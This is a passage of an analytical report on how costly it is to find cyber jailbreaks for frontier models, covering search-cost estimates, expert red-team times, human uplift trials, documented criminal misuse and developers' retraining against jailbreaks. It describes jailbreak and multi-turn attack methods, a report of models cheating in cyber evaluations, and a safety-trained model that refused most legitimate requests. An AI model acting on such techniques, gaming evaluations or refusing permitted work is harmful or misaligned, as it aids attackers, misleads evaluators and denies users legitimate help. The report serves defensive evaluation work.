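Suppose a share *p* of all the prompts that the program could assemble are universal cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 independent random draws include none of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

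*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If more than 0.3% of the prompts worked, a search of this size would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the prompts work.

Even a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among the program's 100 million possible prompts, and there could be that many even if a sample of 1,000 prompts contained none.

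The $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. If at most about three prompts in 1,000 work, an attacker drawing at random will need at least 333 tries on average to find one, and FAR.AI converts this into dollars. The result is a lower bound on his average spending. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least he will have to spend, which is too strong, because if exactly 0.3% of prompts worked, he would have a 26% chance of finding one within his first 100.

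The report gives the same $14,200 bound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the search also found no jailbreak. The bound therefore reflects the size of the search and can't be used to rank the models for which it found none. Fable 5 may be far harder to jailbreak than Sol, or far easier.

Judge error could also hide a few successes. In a check against human readers, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 5 of 44 real cyber jailbreaks, or 11%. A prompt that actually worked on 80% of cyber requests would score about 71% with this judge and fall short of the threshold. This probably didn't change the main result, because human readers also checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two similarly well-guarded models, and found no jailbreaks after a second review.

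None of this arithmetic applies to a better search. The 0.3% describes random draws from one collection of fixed prompts. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Tests with adaptive attacks suggest that a jailbreak's chance of success depends heavily on the search method. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Cisco's tests of general harms. Against Claude models, a few per cent of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with between 11% and 16% of attacks that adapted over a conversation. Against GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%.

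In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-guarded systems. An August article in AI Frontiers, which Gleave co-wrote, reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Sol's zero in FAR.AI's table therefore reflects the limits of FAR.AI's search rather than immunity to jailbreaks.

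### Hours of expert work

AISI's staff attack models by hand as well as with software, and they record how long the attacks take. These times depend partly on the domain, since developers guard some subjects much more heavily than others.

| What AISI attacked | Risk domain | Time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| One model in a December 2025 talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
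| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| Two models released six months apart | Not stated | 10 minutes for the older, over 7 hours for the newer |
| The latest models of several companies | Not stated | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, and the others come from Davies, who also said his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. Davies did not tie the seven-hour figure to any subject, so it shouldn't be cited as a figure for hacking requests.

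GPT-5.5 is the most useful case because two groups searched it for jailbreaks. AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. FAR.AI then tried its 1,500 prompts on the same model and found nothing. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, which may explain part of the difference, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version held up. The updates may not account for all of it, because AISI's experts also had much more freedom to adapt.

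At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200. That is less than a tenth of the lower bound that FAR.AI calculates when its own search finds nothing, so a jailbreak isn't necessarily expensive to find just because random search is. The $1,200 doesn't include the years it takes to become that expert.

Davies attributed the longer times mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and training, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. If he is right, a more capable model won't necessarily have stronger safeguards, and an attacker may find the next release easier to jailbreak than the last.

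### Safeguard results for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The search, which was not limited to cyber requests, would have cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, roughly 70 times FAR.AI's $14,200. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the same card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduces and fixes the jailbreaks that testers report.

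The card also shows that the improvement came mainly from the safeguards around the model. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when tested without the surrounding safeguards, so an attacker who got past the classifiers would find it little harder to jailbreak than its predecessor.

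OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much effort it takes to find a prompt that works. Someone would have to run a search to learn whether it takes an hour or a month. OpenAI measured Astra's skill at writing exploits with the production safeguards switched off, so those scores indicate how much an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, not how hard that is. OpenAI has admitted that jailbreak resistance declined in the GPT-6.2 models, which is a good reason not to assume that any of these results apply to a successor.

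Independent testing of the newest Claude and Gemini models has focused on failures other than cyber jailbreaks. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December. Gemini 4 Argon did best in its prompt-injection tests, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google may have fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a prompt-injection score is not evidence that it did.

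Rankings also go out of date quickly. In August, the security vendor F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its general security index, which agreed with FAR.AI's results. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. The index isn't specific to hacking, so it can't show that Grok's cyber safeguards improved, but the change in rank makes $206 a poor estimate for any Grok model after 4.5.

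### Why an attacker's costs differ from a tester's

FAR.AI's formula covers only the charges for using the model. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took a skilled team to build. The announcement therefore warns that the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not a market price. A newcomer would have to write similar software or pay someone who has it. But many of the techniques are public, and an expert who picks among them by experience would need far fewer attempts than the random search did.

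The formula also leaves out the accounts an attacker loses to bans. Fable 5 blocked every plain cyber request, and each block gives Anthropic a record to act on. OpenAI also monitors conversations. An outsider would therefore probably pay more than a tester to find a jailbreak on these two services, and the actual cost gap between them and the weaker models is probably wider than in FAR.AI's figures.

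An attacker can avoid some of the tester's expenses. FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker tests a prompt on 103 requests to confirm that it works, but a real attacker who wants a single exploit can stop as soon as he gets it. A narrow jailbreak would be enough for him, and the tests in FAR.AI's table don't count those. But an attacker planning a long operation may need a jailbreak that does more than FAR.AI's test confirms.

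The cost of using a jailbreak also depends on how long it lasts. One that costs $200 and stops working after two days costs more per day than one that costs $1,200 and lasts two months. AI Frontiers reports that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Its other author, Rich Barton-Cooper, sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Jailbreaks may also last longest on the models that are cheapest to jailbreak.

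### Moving to the least protected model

An attacker who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok, and can keep trying other models until he finds one that helps, gives up or attracts attention. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field therefore depends on the weakest frontier model an attacker can access.

FAR.AI's costs can be turned into *s*, the chance in the uplift formula that a search succeeds within a budget. If each dollar of searching is as likely to succeed as the last, an attacker with budget *B* facing an expected cost *C* succeeds with probability

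*s* = 1 − e^(−*B*/*C*)

With a budget of $1,000 and the cyber costs above, this gives a 99% chance of finding a working jailbreak on Grok 4.5, 82% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at most about 7% on Fable 5 or Sol. The 7% applies only to FAR.AI's kind of search, and an attacker with AISI's skills would do much better.

Whether he should switch also depends on what the weaker model can do. If the two models' answers are equally usable, Grok is the better choice unless Fable's answers would raise his chance of success about 15 times as much as Grok's. A difference that large is hard to imagine for routine work, such as writing a tool that many models can write. But if he needs to find a flaw that only the strongest model can find, the weaker model's advantage *a* may be zero, in which case an easy-to-find jailbreak doesn't help him. The weakest model therefore sets the level of protection only for tasks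 it can perform.

Anyone with the necessary skill and hardware can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so for them *s* is close to 1. Davies reported much less progress in protecting models that attackers can alter directly. F5 says the capability gap between open and closed models is narrowing.

FAR.AI's own method shows how useful jailbroken open-weight models can be. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to produce the harmful answers it needed for writing its scoring criteria. It also used open-weight models to rate the test requests, because commercial ones often refused. An attacker with the same 72 cyber requests could have got answers the same way, without using Fable 5. It is unclear how much better Fable 5's answers would have been.

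## Whether model access raises what attackers can do

Researchers have measured uplift by giving the same hacking exercises to people with and without access to a model. These trials show how much access helps, but not how much more an attacker gains by searching for a jailbreak, because a model with its safeguards on still answers many security questions.

Suppose an attacker would succeed 20% of the time without AI, 30% with a model as its developer sells it, and 34% with the same model jailbroken. Access to the model raises his success rate by 10 percentage points, and the jailbreak raises it by another 4. The published trials measure the effect of access. They also give some indication of the effect of jailbreaking, because researchers can count how often refusals hindered participants.

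### RAND's randomised trial

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found that leading models complied with most requests for help on realistic security tasks but were only moderately accurate. They argued that evaluators must also consider which attackers would adopt such tools and how much harm would follow. A trial with human participants comes closer to measuring these factors than a test of the model alone.

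AISI commissioned a study from RAND, a non-profit research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants tested between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exercises covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws, and included three attack chains that each ran from the start of an operation to its end.

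Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completing a chain were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced them. The largest difference appeared among novices on the easiest chain:

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
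| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

A rough calculation shows how uncertain these numbers are. If the study had equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each of the four groups had about 39 people. With completion rates between 20% and 40%, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is about 20 percentage points, so the true effect on novices could be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points. The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because the difference between their gains (18 and 5 points) has a margin of about 29 points.

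The speed figures may also understate how much faster AI made individual participants, because they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have dropped out, which would add slower finishers to the AI group but not to the other.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar benefit, though for a single student.

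An attacker might benefit from AI that can't carry out a whole attack. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that tests of complete attacks can hide progress on the few steps that are hardest for people. If an attacker can do everything except one of these steps, a model that would fail the full test may still give him all the help he needs. Aguirre and colleagues likewise recommend measuring these bottleneck tasks.

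### What the refusals cost

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one query. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. That is a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people.

A tool that immediately supplied a working prompt would have saved those 16 people time and might have kept some from giving up. It would have barely helped people who got past a refusal with one or two follow-ups, and would not have helped the half who were never refused. For example, if it had raised the completion rate among the 16 by 20 percentage points, the rate for the whole AI group would have risen by 4 points.

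The harder chains give another reason to doubt that refusals were the main obstacle. Nearly everyone failed them, so most of the people who were never refused must have failed them too. But some of these people may not have got far enough to ask for anything a model would refuse, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A better prompt could make more of a difference on a newer service. Claude Fable 5 blocked all of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests, so novices using it for these exercises would probably be refused far more often than RAND's participants were. A prompt that got past the refusals would also give them a much stronger model than those participants had.

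### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND repeated its challenges with newer models in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write files and run commands. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The human participants had worked for up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost never solved them.

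The prompts were simple and contained no real hacking knowledge. The human operator did little except deal with processes that hung. If the models refused anything, plain prompting got past it, so an attacker facing these challenges would not have needed a prompt search. In the uplift formula, *a* is close to zero when ordinary use of the same model already succeeds.

At least three things changed between the two studies. The models were newer, they ran commands instead of giving advice, and people no longer had to carry out each step. A novice with a chatbot has to understand a suggestion, type the command, notice that it failed and paste the relevant part of the error back into the chat. An agent does all this itself and can repeat it many times in an hour. In the first trial, AI helped novices get started but seldom helped them finish, as one would expect if the human was the bottleneck.

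Because all three changed together, the retest can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the effects by running the 2025 models as agents and by giving novices the newer models as chatbots. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker choosing a tool today, but it affects which safeguards are useful. If the ability to act accounts for most of the improvement, a developer could reduce the danger by controlling which accounts can run commands, even if models still give some harmful advice.

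Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This goes further than their exercises can establish, because a capture-the-flag challenge always contains an exploitable flaw and nobody is watching the machine. A real attacker has to find a victim with such a flaw, avoid detection and get something of value out. A model might also help with a task labelled as an exercise but refuse the same steps against a named company.

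The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. Defenders who clean up only part of a break-in could therefore make the next attack easier. The reuse also means that at least one of the measured times or costs may be lower than it would have been from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, and they note that exercises like theirs leave out any help AI gives defenders.

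### Novices, experts and speed

"Script kiddies" are attackers with little skill who rely on other people's code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight attack tasks that such a person might attempt, and divided each into steps that looked harmless separately. Ten models from mid-2025 rarely refused the steps, though the same models recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. Experts had checked that the steps were feasible. Real script kiddies would have to plan the steps themselves, which takes some of the knowledge they lack.

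In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from the models and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. This is better evidence of uplift than RAND's chain completions, partly because counting steps detects progress that a pass-or-fail score misses, but one more step is of little use to an attacker who still can't finish.

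In a second analysis, which treated each task as a separate comparison, an attempt with model-written code had an estimated 59% chance of beating one without, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks to compare.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain could be luck, because people who do unusually badly in one setting tend to do better in the next, whatever tools they have.

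Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice and training, made a much larger comparison, between 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. The teams competed in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team still beat the best AI team, solving all 36 challenges against 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

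Speed showed the opposite pattern, with the strongest AI teams working three to four times as fast as their human counterparts. Weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The title of SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) fits these speed figures but not the solve rates, because weaker AI teams solved more than comparable human ones.

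The overall ratio of 3.2 probably overstates what AI adds, because teams were not randomly assigned to use it. People who set up an agent may also be more serious about the contest. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. The ratio of 1.69 for the top teams is less affected by this problem, since casual entrants rarely reach the top 5%.

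The effect also varied with the task. AI teams' advantage was largest, at 3.89 times, on medium-difficulty challenges, and no AI team solved three of the hardest. AI teams did best in structured areas such as secure coding, while elite human teams nearly matched them in reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code.

Hack The Box has a commercial interest in concluding that people still need training, but its solve rates, like RAND's and Che's results, show less skilled people gaining more. This agreement makes all three more credible, although none of them tested criminals choosing their own targets.

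AI may still help experts do more damage. A skilled attacker who would have broken into a given company anyway is no more likely to succeed there with AI, so the uplift formula gives zero. But if AI lets him work three times as fast, he can attack three companies in the time one used to take. A complete estimate would have to count attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds. Strong teams also seem quicker to adopt the tools. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest used agents, though the company doesn't claim that the agents caused their high ranking.

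### Cyber ranges

Models that anyone could buy were able to complete RAND's challenges. Tests in which no safeguard stops the attack help show what a jailbreak might unlock in a stronger model. AISI runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

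Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model to which Anthropic restricted access, was the first model to complete either range. In AISI's later testing, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

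These results are relevant to the dispute between US officials and security leaders over whether Mythos-class models were uniquely good at hacking. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed about equally on isolated expert-level challenges. Digital Watch reports average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview did better on the ranges, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. If two equally good models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence for the officials, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. None of these tests used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so they don't settle the dispute over those two models.

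Long attacks also make a jailbreak's job harder. If each of the 32 steps succeeds or fails independently, a model that completes the whole range 60% of the time must succeed at about 98.4% of them, because 0.984³² ≈ 0.6. Now suppose safeguards also stop one step in twenty and the agent can't find another way. The chance of completing the range falls to

0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12, or 12%

An attacker who wants the full 60% therefore needs a jailbreak that works on practically every request, or an agent that can get around refusals. AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on practically all of OpenAI's test requests, so an attacker who had it might have come close to the model's performance on the range, depending on how much the jailbreak reduced its accuracy.

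A jailbroken agent also needs time to work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose roughly logarithmically with the computing power an agent could use during the task. Each doubling of computing power improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. If a developer notices an attack and closes the account halfway through, the attacker loses the later steps even though the jailbreak still works.

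Nobody defends AISI's ranges as a company would defend its own network. Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Some evidence suggests that defences make a large difference. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the US contractor Booz Allen Hamilton says that misleading AI attackers with false leads cut their success by more than 95% in its own tests. But the company sells a product that does this, and attackers who know about the false leads might learn to ignore them.

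There is also some doubt about the scores themselves. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that retrieves the hidden token by an unintended route has not necessarily shown the skill the evaluator meant to measure.

### How long a jailbreak's advantage lasts

The range scores show what an attacker could gain over having no AI, but an attacker without access to a leading closed model could still use an open-weight one. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

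This lag sets a rough limit on how long jailbreaking a given model is useful. RAND's agent used models that were on sale by April 2026. If a four-to-seven-month lag also holds for RAND's challenges, open-weight models able to solve them would have appeared by November. After that, an attacker who can run those open-weight models would gain nothing on these challenges by jailbreaking the original ones. Jailbreaking would still help with tasks that only the newest closed models can do, until open-weight models could do them too after a similar lag.

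Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) goes further, describing smaller open models, especially groups of them working together, as "just as good" as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. It predicts that guardrails will fail in the long term because people will pass unguarded models around. AISI's measurements support this prediction better than the claim that open models are just as good, since they show open models four to seven months behind. That gap is short, but defenders can use it to repair flaws that only the newest models can find. It can also last longer for an individual attacker, who may not be able to afford the hardware that a large open-weight model needs.

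### Documented misuse

Experiments show what people could do with a model, while records of real attacks show what they have done, but without a control group. The most useful detail in these records is how attackers got models to help.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year, 560 used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

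Anthropic sees this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous, and says models now carry out advanced steps for people who couldn't have done them alone. That is plausible, especially after RAND's retest. But the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and had enough information to analyse. Better detection of serious attackers would also have raised the share, and the company has no record of what the same people could do without Claude. The analysis sorts accounts by how they used the model, so it doesn't show how many needed a jailbreak.

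The case with the highest risk score is a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002. Anthropic says the attackers "manipulated" Claude Code into trying to break into targets around the world. The agent ran commands, exploited flaws and stole credentials, and it needed human input only at a few key moments. The manipulation amounts to a jailbreak, but Anthropic's analysis describes no automated search for the prompts. It attributes the danger to the software the attackers built around the model to link the stages of the attack. The operation used 30 distinct techniques, about as many as some medium-risk accounts.

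Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, was able to read attackers' own prompts, because careless attackers had left logs on their machines. It found that most got models to comply by simple means, and saw no sophisticated technique for deceiving them. The cases differ in how much the safeguards got in the way:

| Case | Did a model resist? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person building a tool to flood targets with traffic | Repeatedly, but only after writing the basic tool | The operator knew little programming and struggled to repair and extend the tool |
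| A bulk-mail operator | At first, with a warning that the plan came close to phishing | A large but unreliable mailing system |
| An attacker targeting cryptocurrency apps | Yes | The attacker switched to an uncensored model and stole data on more than 1,300 users |
| Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit | Little or no sign of it | Several break-ins, mainly in South-East Asia |

The cryptocurrency case is the closest to a direct test of how much refusals hinder an attacker, because the same person tried the same work on a guarded model and an uncensored one. He lost a lot of time on the guarded model, then the uncensored one did the job quickly. For this task, a perfect jailbreak of the guarded model would have saved him some effort but wouldn't have given him an ability he lacked. The person with the traffic tool stayed with a model that kept refusing, so attackers don't always switch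 models, at least when they don't know where else to go.

Talos also concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what he gets out of AI. The mail operator, for example, understood bulk email well but had limited programming ability, and Talos judged that AI had greatly extended what he could do. Yet his system never authenticated its messages properly in the period Talos's records cover, and he spent much of his time asking the model to fix problems it had caused. This is consistent with the trials in which novices gained most, because a novice may improve more from a low starting point and still end up with something that barely works.

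Other accounts from July 2026 describe wider use. DiMolfetta's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026) reports that researchers found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut* mentions what was purportedly the first ransomware intrusion run entirely by an AI agent. Blackpoint, which sells security services, adds that most documented use still makes existing attacks more efficient.

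Neither Anthropic's analysis nor Talos's describes an attacker running an automated prompt search. The obvious explanation is that attackers didn't need one, because simple persuasion or an uncensored model was enough. But these sources are also poorly suited to detecting such searches. Talos read logs that people had failed to delete, mostly from coding tools and chat applications, while a search program would more likely send its prompts directly to a developer's service. A group capable of building one might also delete its logs. Developers are much better placed to look for these searches because they can see the blocked requests.

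Attackers' past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what they will do next, because they have no reason to pay for an automated search while simple persuasion works. If developers block the simple methods on their strongest models, some attackers will move to open-weight models, and those who need the newest abilities will have more reason to search.

### The missing trial

No published study appears to compare attackers who have a prompt-search tool with attackers who have the same model without one. Estimates of how much the search itself helps attackers therefore rely on other measurements, such as FAR.AI's search costs and AISI's range scores, which come from different models and different requests.

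A direct test would need four groups working on the same tasks:

- one with open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools;
- one with a guarded model and no search tool;
- one with the guarded model and a search tool;
- one with the same model after its developer has removed the safeguards.

The uplift from prompt search would be the third group's result minus the better of the first two groups' results. The fourth group's result would indicate roughly how much even a perfect jailbreak could add. If that group did no better than the first two, prompt search would be pointless for those tasks, however easily it found a prompt.

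Running this with people would be difficult because the effect may be small. In the earlier example, a perfect prompt raised completion by 4 points across the whole AI group. If the rate rose from 20% to 24%, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. That is more than twenty times as many people as RAND had with AI access. The effect could be far larger with a model that refuses nearly everything, and a much smaller trial would then be enough.

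Agents would make the experiment cheaper. A pass through all of RAND's challenges costs less than $20, so 1,700 passes would cost under $34,000. The jailbreak search would add to that cost, and the researchers would have to choose harder tasks, since an agent with plain prompts already solves RAND's. They would also need the developer's permission, or bans would end many runs early. But agents can't show how a person reacts to a third or fourth refusal, so researchers would still need some human participants to learn how many give up and how many switch to another model.

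## Whether running the search helps defenders more than attackers

A developer and an attacker can run the same search, but only the developer can fix the weaknesses it finds. The attacker keeps a successful prompt and uses it until it stops working. The developer can train the model on that prompt, and a fix that works protects the whole service at once. Whether the search helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends on how many weaknesses the developer finds first and how well its fixes work against prompts the developer hasn't seen.

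### The test-and-retrain cycle

A careful developer starts running the search against the whole system before release. It can also pay outsiders to help. In one early bounty programme, Anthropic let participants attack an unreleased safety system and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk domains such as chemical and biological weapons. In a later programme, Anthropic had outsiders test updated classifiers before their public release.

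The developer then discards prompts the judge wrongly counted as successes and those that drifted towards harmless requests, because training on them would teach the system to refuse legitimate work. It groups the rest by the weakness they exploit, since a search often returns hundreds of variations on one idea.

The developer then repairs the weakness by retraining the model on the successful prompts, each paired with the answer it should have given, or by retraining a classifier with the prompts as labelled examples. In both cases, the training data also needs legitimate requests that look similar, or the system may learn to block the whole subject.

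The developer then tests the repaired system on attacks held out of the training data. Suppose 1,000 successful prompts come from ten techniques. If the developer holds back 200 at random, they will almost certainly include all ten techniques, and the test will measure only how well the system handles variations on techniques it was trained on. Holding back every prompt from two of the techniques better measures how it handles new ones. A fresh search against the repaired system is better still, because it can also find weaknesses that the repair created.

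Finally, the developer sends legitimate requests to the old and new versions and compares their false refusals. Timm and colleagues also advise developers to turn each jailbreak into a reusable template for later tests, which would help catch an old weakness that returns in a new model.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system has 20 separate weaknesses and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. Without repairs, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. If the developer has a 90% chance of finding and repairing each weakness first, the attacker's chance falls to about 18%. But if half of those repairs are too narrow to work, it is about 68%, and most of the benefit of the developer's search is lost. These figures assume that the two searches are unrelated, and the developer does better if both sides tend to find the same weaknesses first.

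### Why a repair may fail on new prompts

Training examples rarely show which of their features matter. If every successful prompt in the training data has the same odd layout, a classifier can block them all by detecting that layout. An attacker who changes the layout but keeps the technique may still get through.

Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the techniques in new forms. Many of the new versions worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any patching SpaceXAI and Google had done evidently didn't cover the underlying techniques.

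A fix in one domain may not carry over to another. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, including cybersecurity, the numbers stayed about the same or rose.

A model's settings can also affect how often jailbreaks succeed. Help Net Security reports that in Cisco's tests, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. The tests covered general harms rather than hacking, but a developer that tested only with reasoning on would have greatly underestimated what users could get with it off.

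### PurpCode

Liu and colleagues went through most of this cycle in public when they built PurpCode, their safer coding model. They started with about 93,000 plain prompts. Some asked for help with attacks, and the rest tried to get a model to write code with security flaws. They used a sample of these to generate about 27,000 single-message jailbreak prompts and 6,500 multi-message ones.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate worked examples of reasoning about security rules. In the second, it answered a much larger set of prompts and received rewards when its answers passed automated checks. These prompts included ordinary programming problems and basic security questions, so a model that refused everything would have lost rewards. They were all single messages, so the second stage left out the 6,500 conversations.

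The researchers applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model and compared the result with the untrained original and with SafeCoder, an earlier training method:

| Measure | Original | After PurpCode training | After SafeCoder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code on the CodeLMSec test | 39.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Safe answers to plain requests for attack help | 99.1% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Suspicious-looking but legitimate requests answered | 90.1% | 97.9% | 26.3% |
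| Programming problems solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 82.4% | 48.8% |
| Programming problems solved, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 66.4% | 59.0% |

SafeCoder shows why the false-refusal check matters. It matches or beats PurpCode on the first two rows, but it refused or failed to answer almost three quarters of the legitimate requests. PurpCode became safer at writing code and more likely to answer, and it lost almost no programming ability.

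PurpCode's clearest gain was in protecting programmers from flawed code. The evidence that it got better at refusing attackers is weaker. On 1,000 plain requests for attack help, unsafe answers rose from about 9 to about 38. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to randomness on a test where most models score nearly perfectly, and they saw slight improvements when they repeated part of the comparison on a larger model. The choice of test questions would not usually produce a rise this large, though results can also vary between training runs.

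The researchers gave the larger model, PurpCode-32B, a harder test. They replayed 1,000 conversations from an Amazon competition in which five university teams had attacked a smaller PurpCode model. PurpCode-32B avoided helping with attacks in 98.2% of them, compared with 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. This is a strong result because the teams had designed the conversations to beat PurpCode. But the conversations were fixed, and live attackers would have adapted to the larger model.

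Liu and colleagues also tested PurpCode-32B against two automated search methods that they had not used to build the training prompts, and it resisted about 96% of those attacks. It did worse against a multi-message attack, resisting 87.8% compared with Sonnet 4's 95.1%. They suspect this is because it was trained on single messages. If so, the training protected the model against new search methods better than against a new form of attack. These models date from 2025, so the comparison is better evidence about the method than about current products.

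### The retrained Fable 5 classifier

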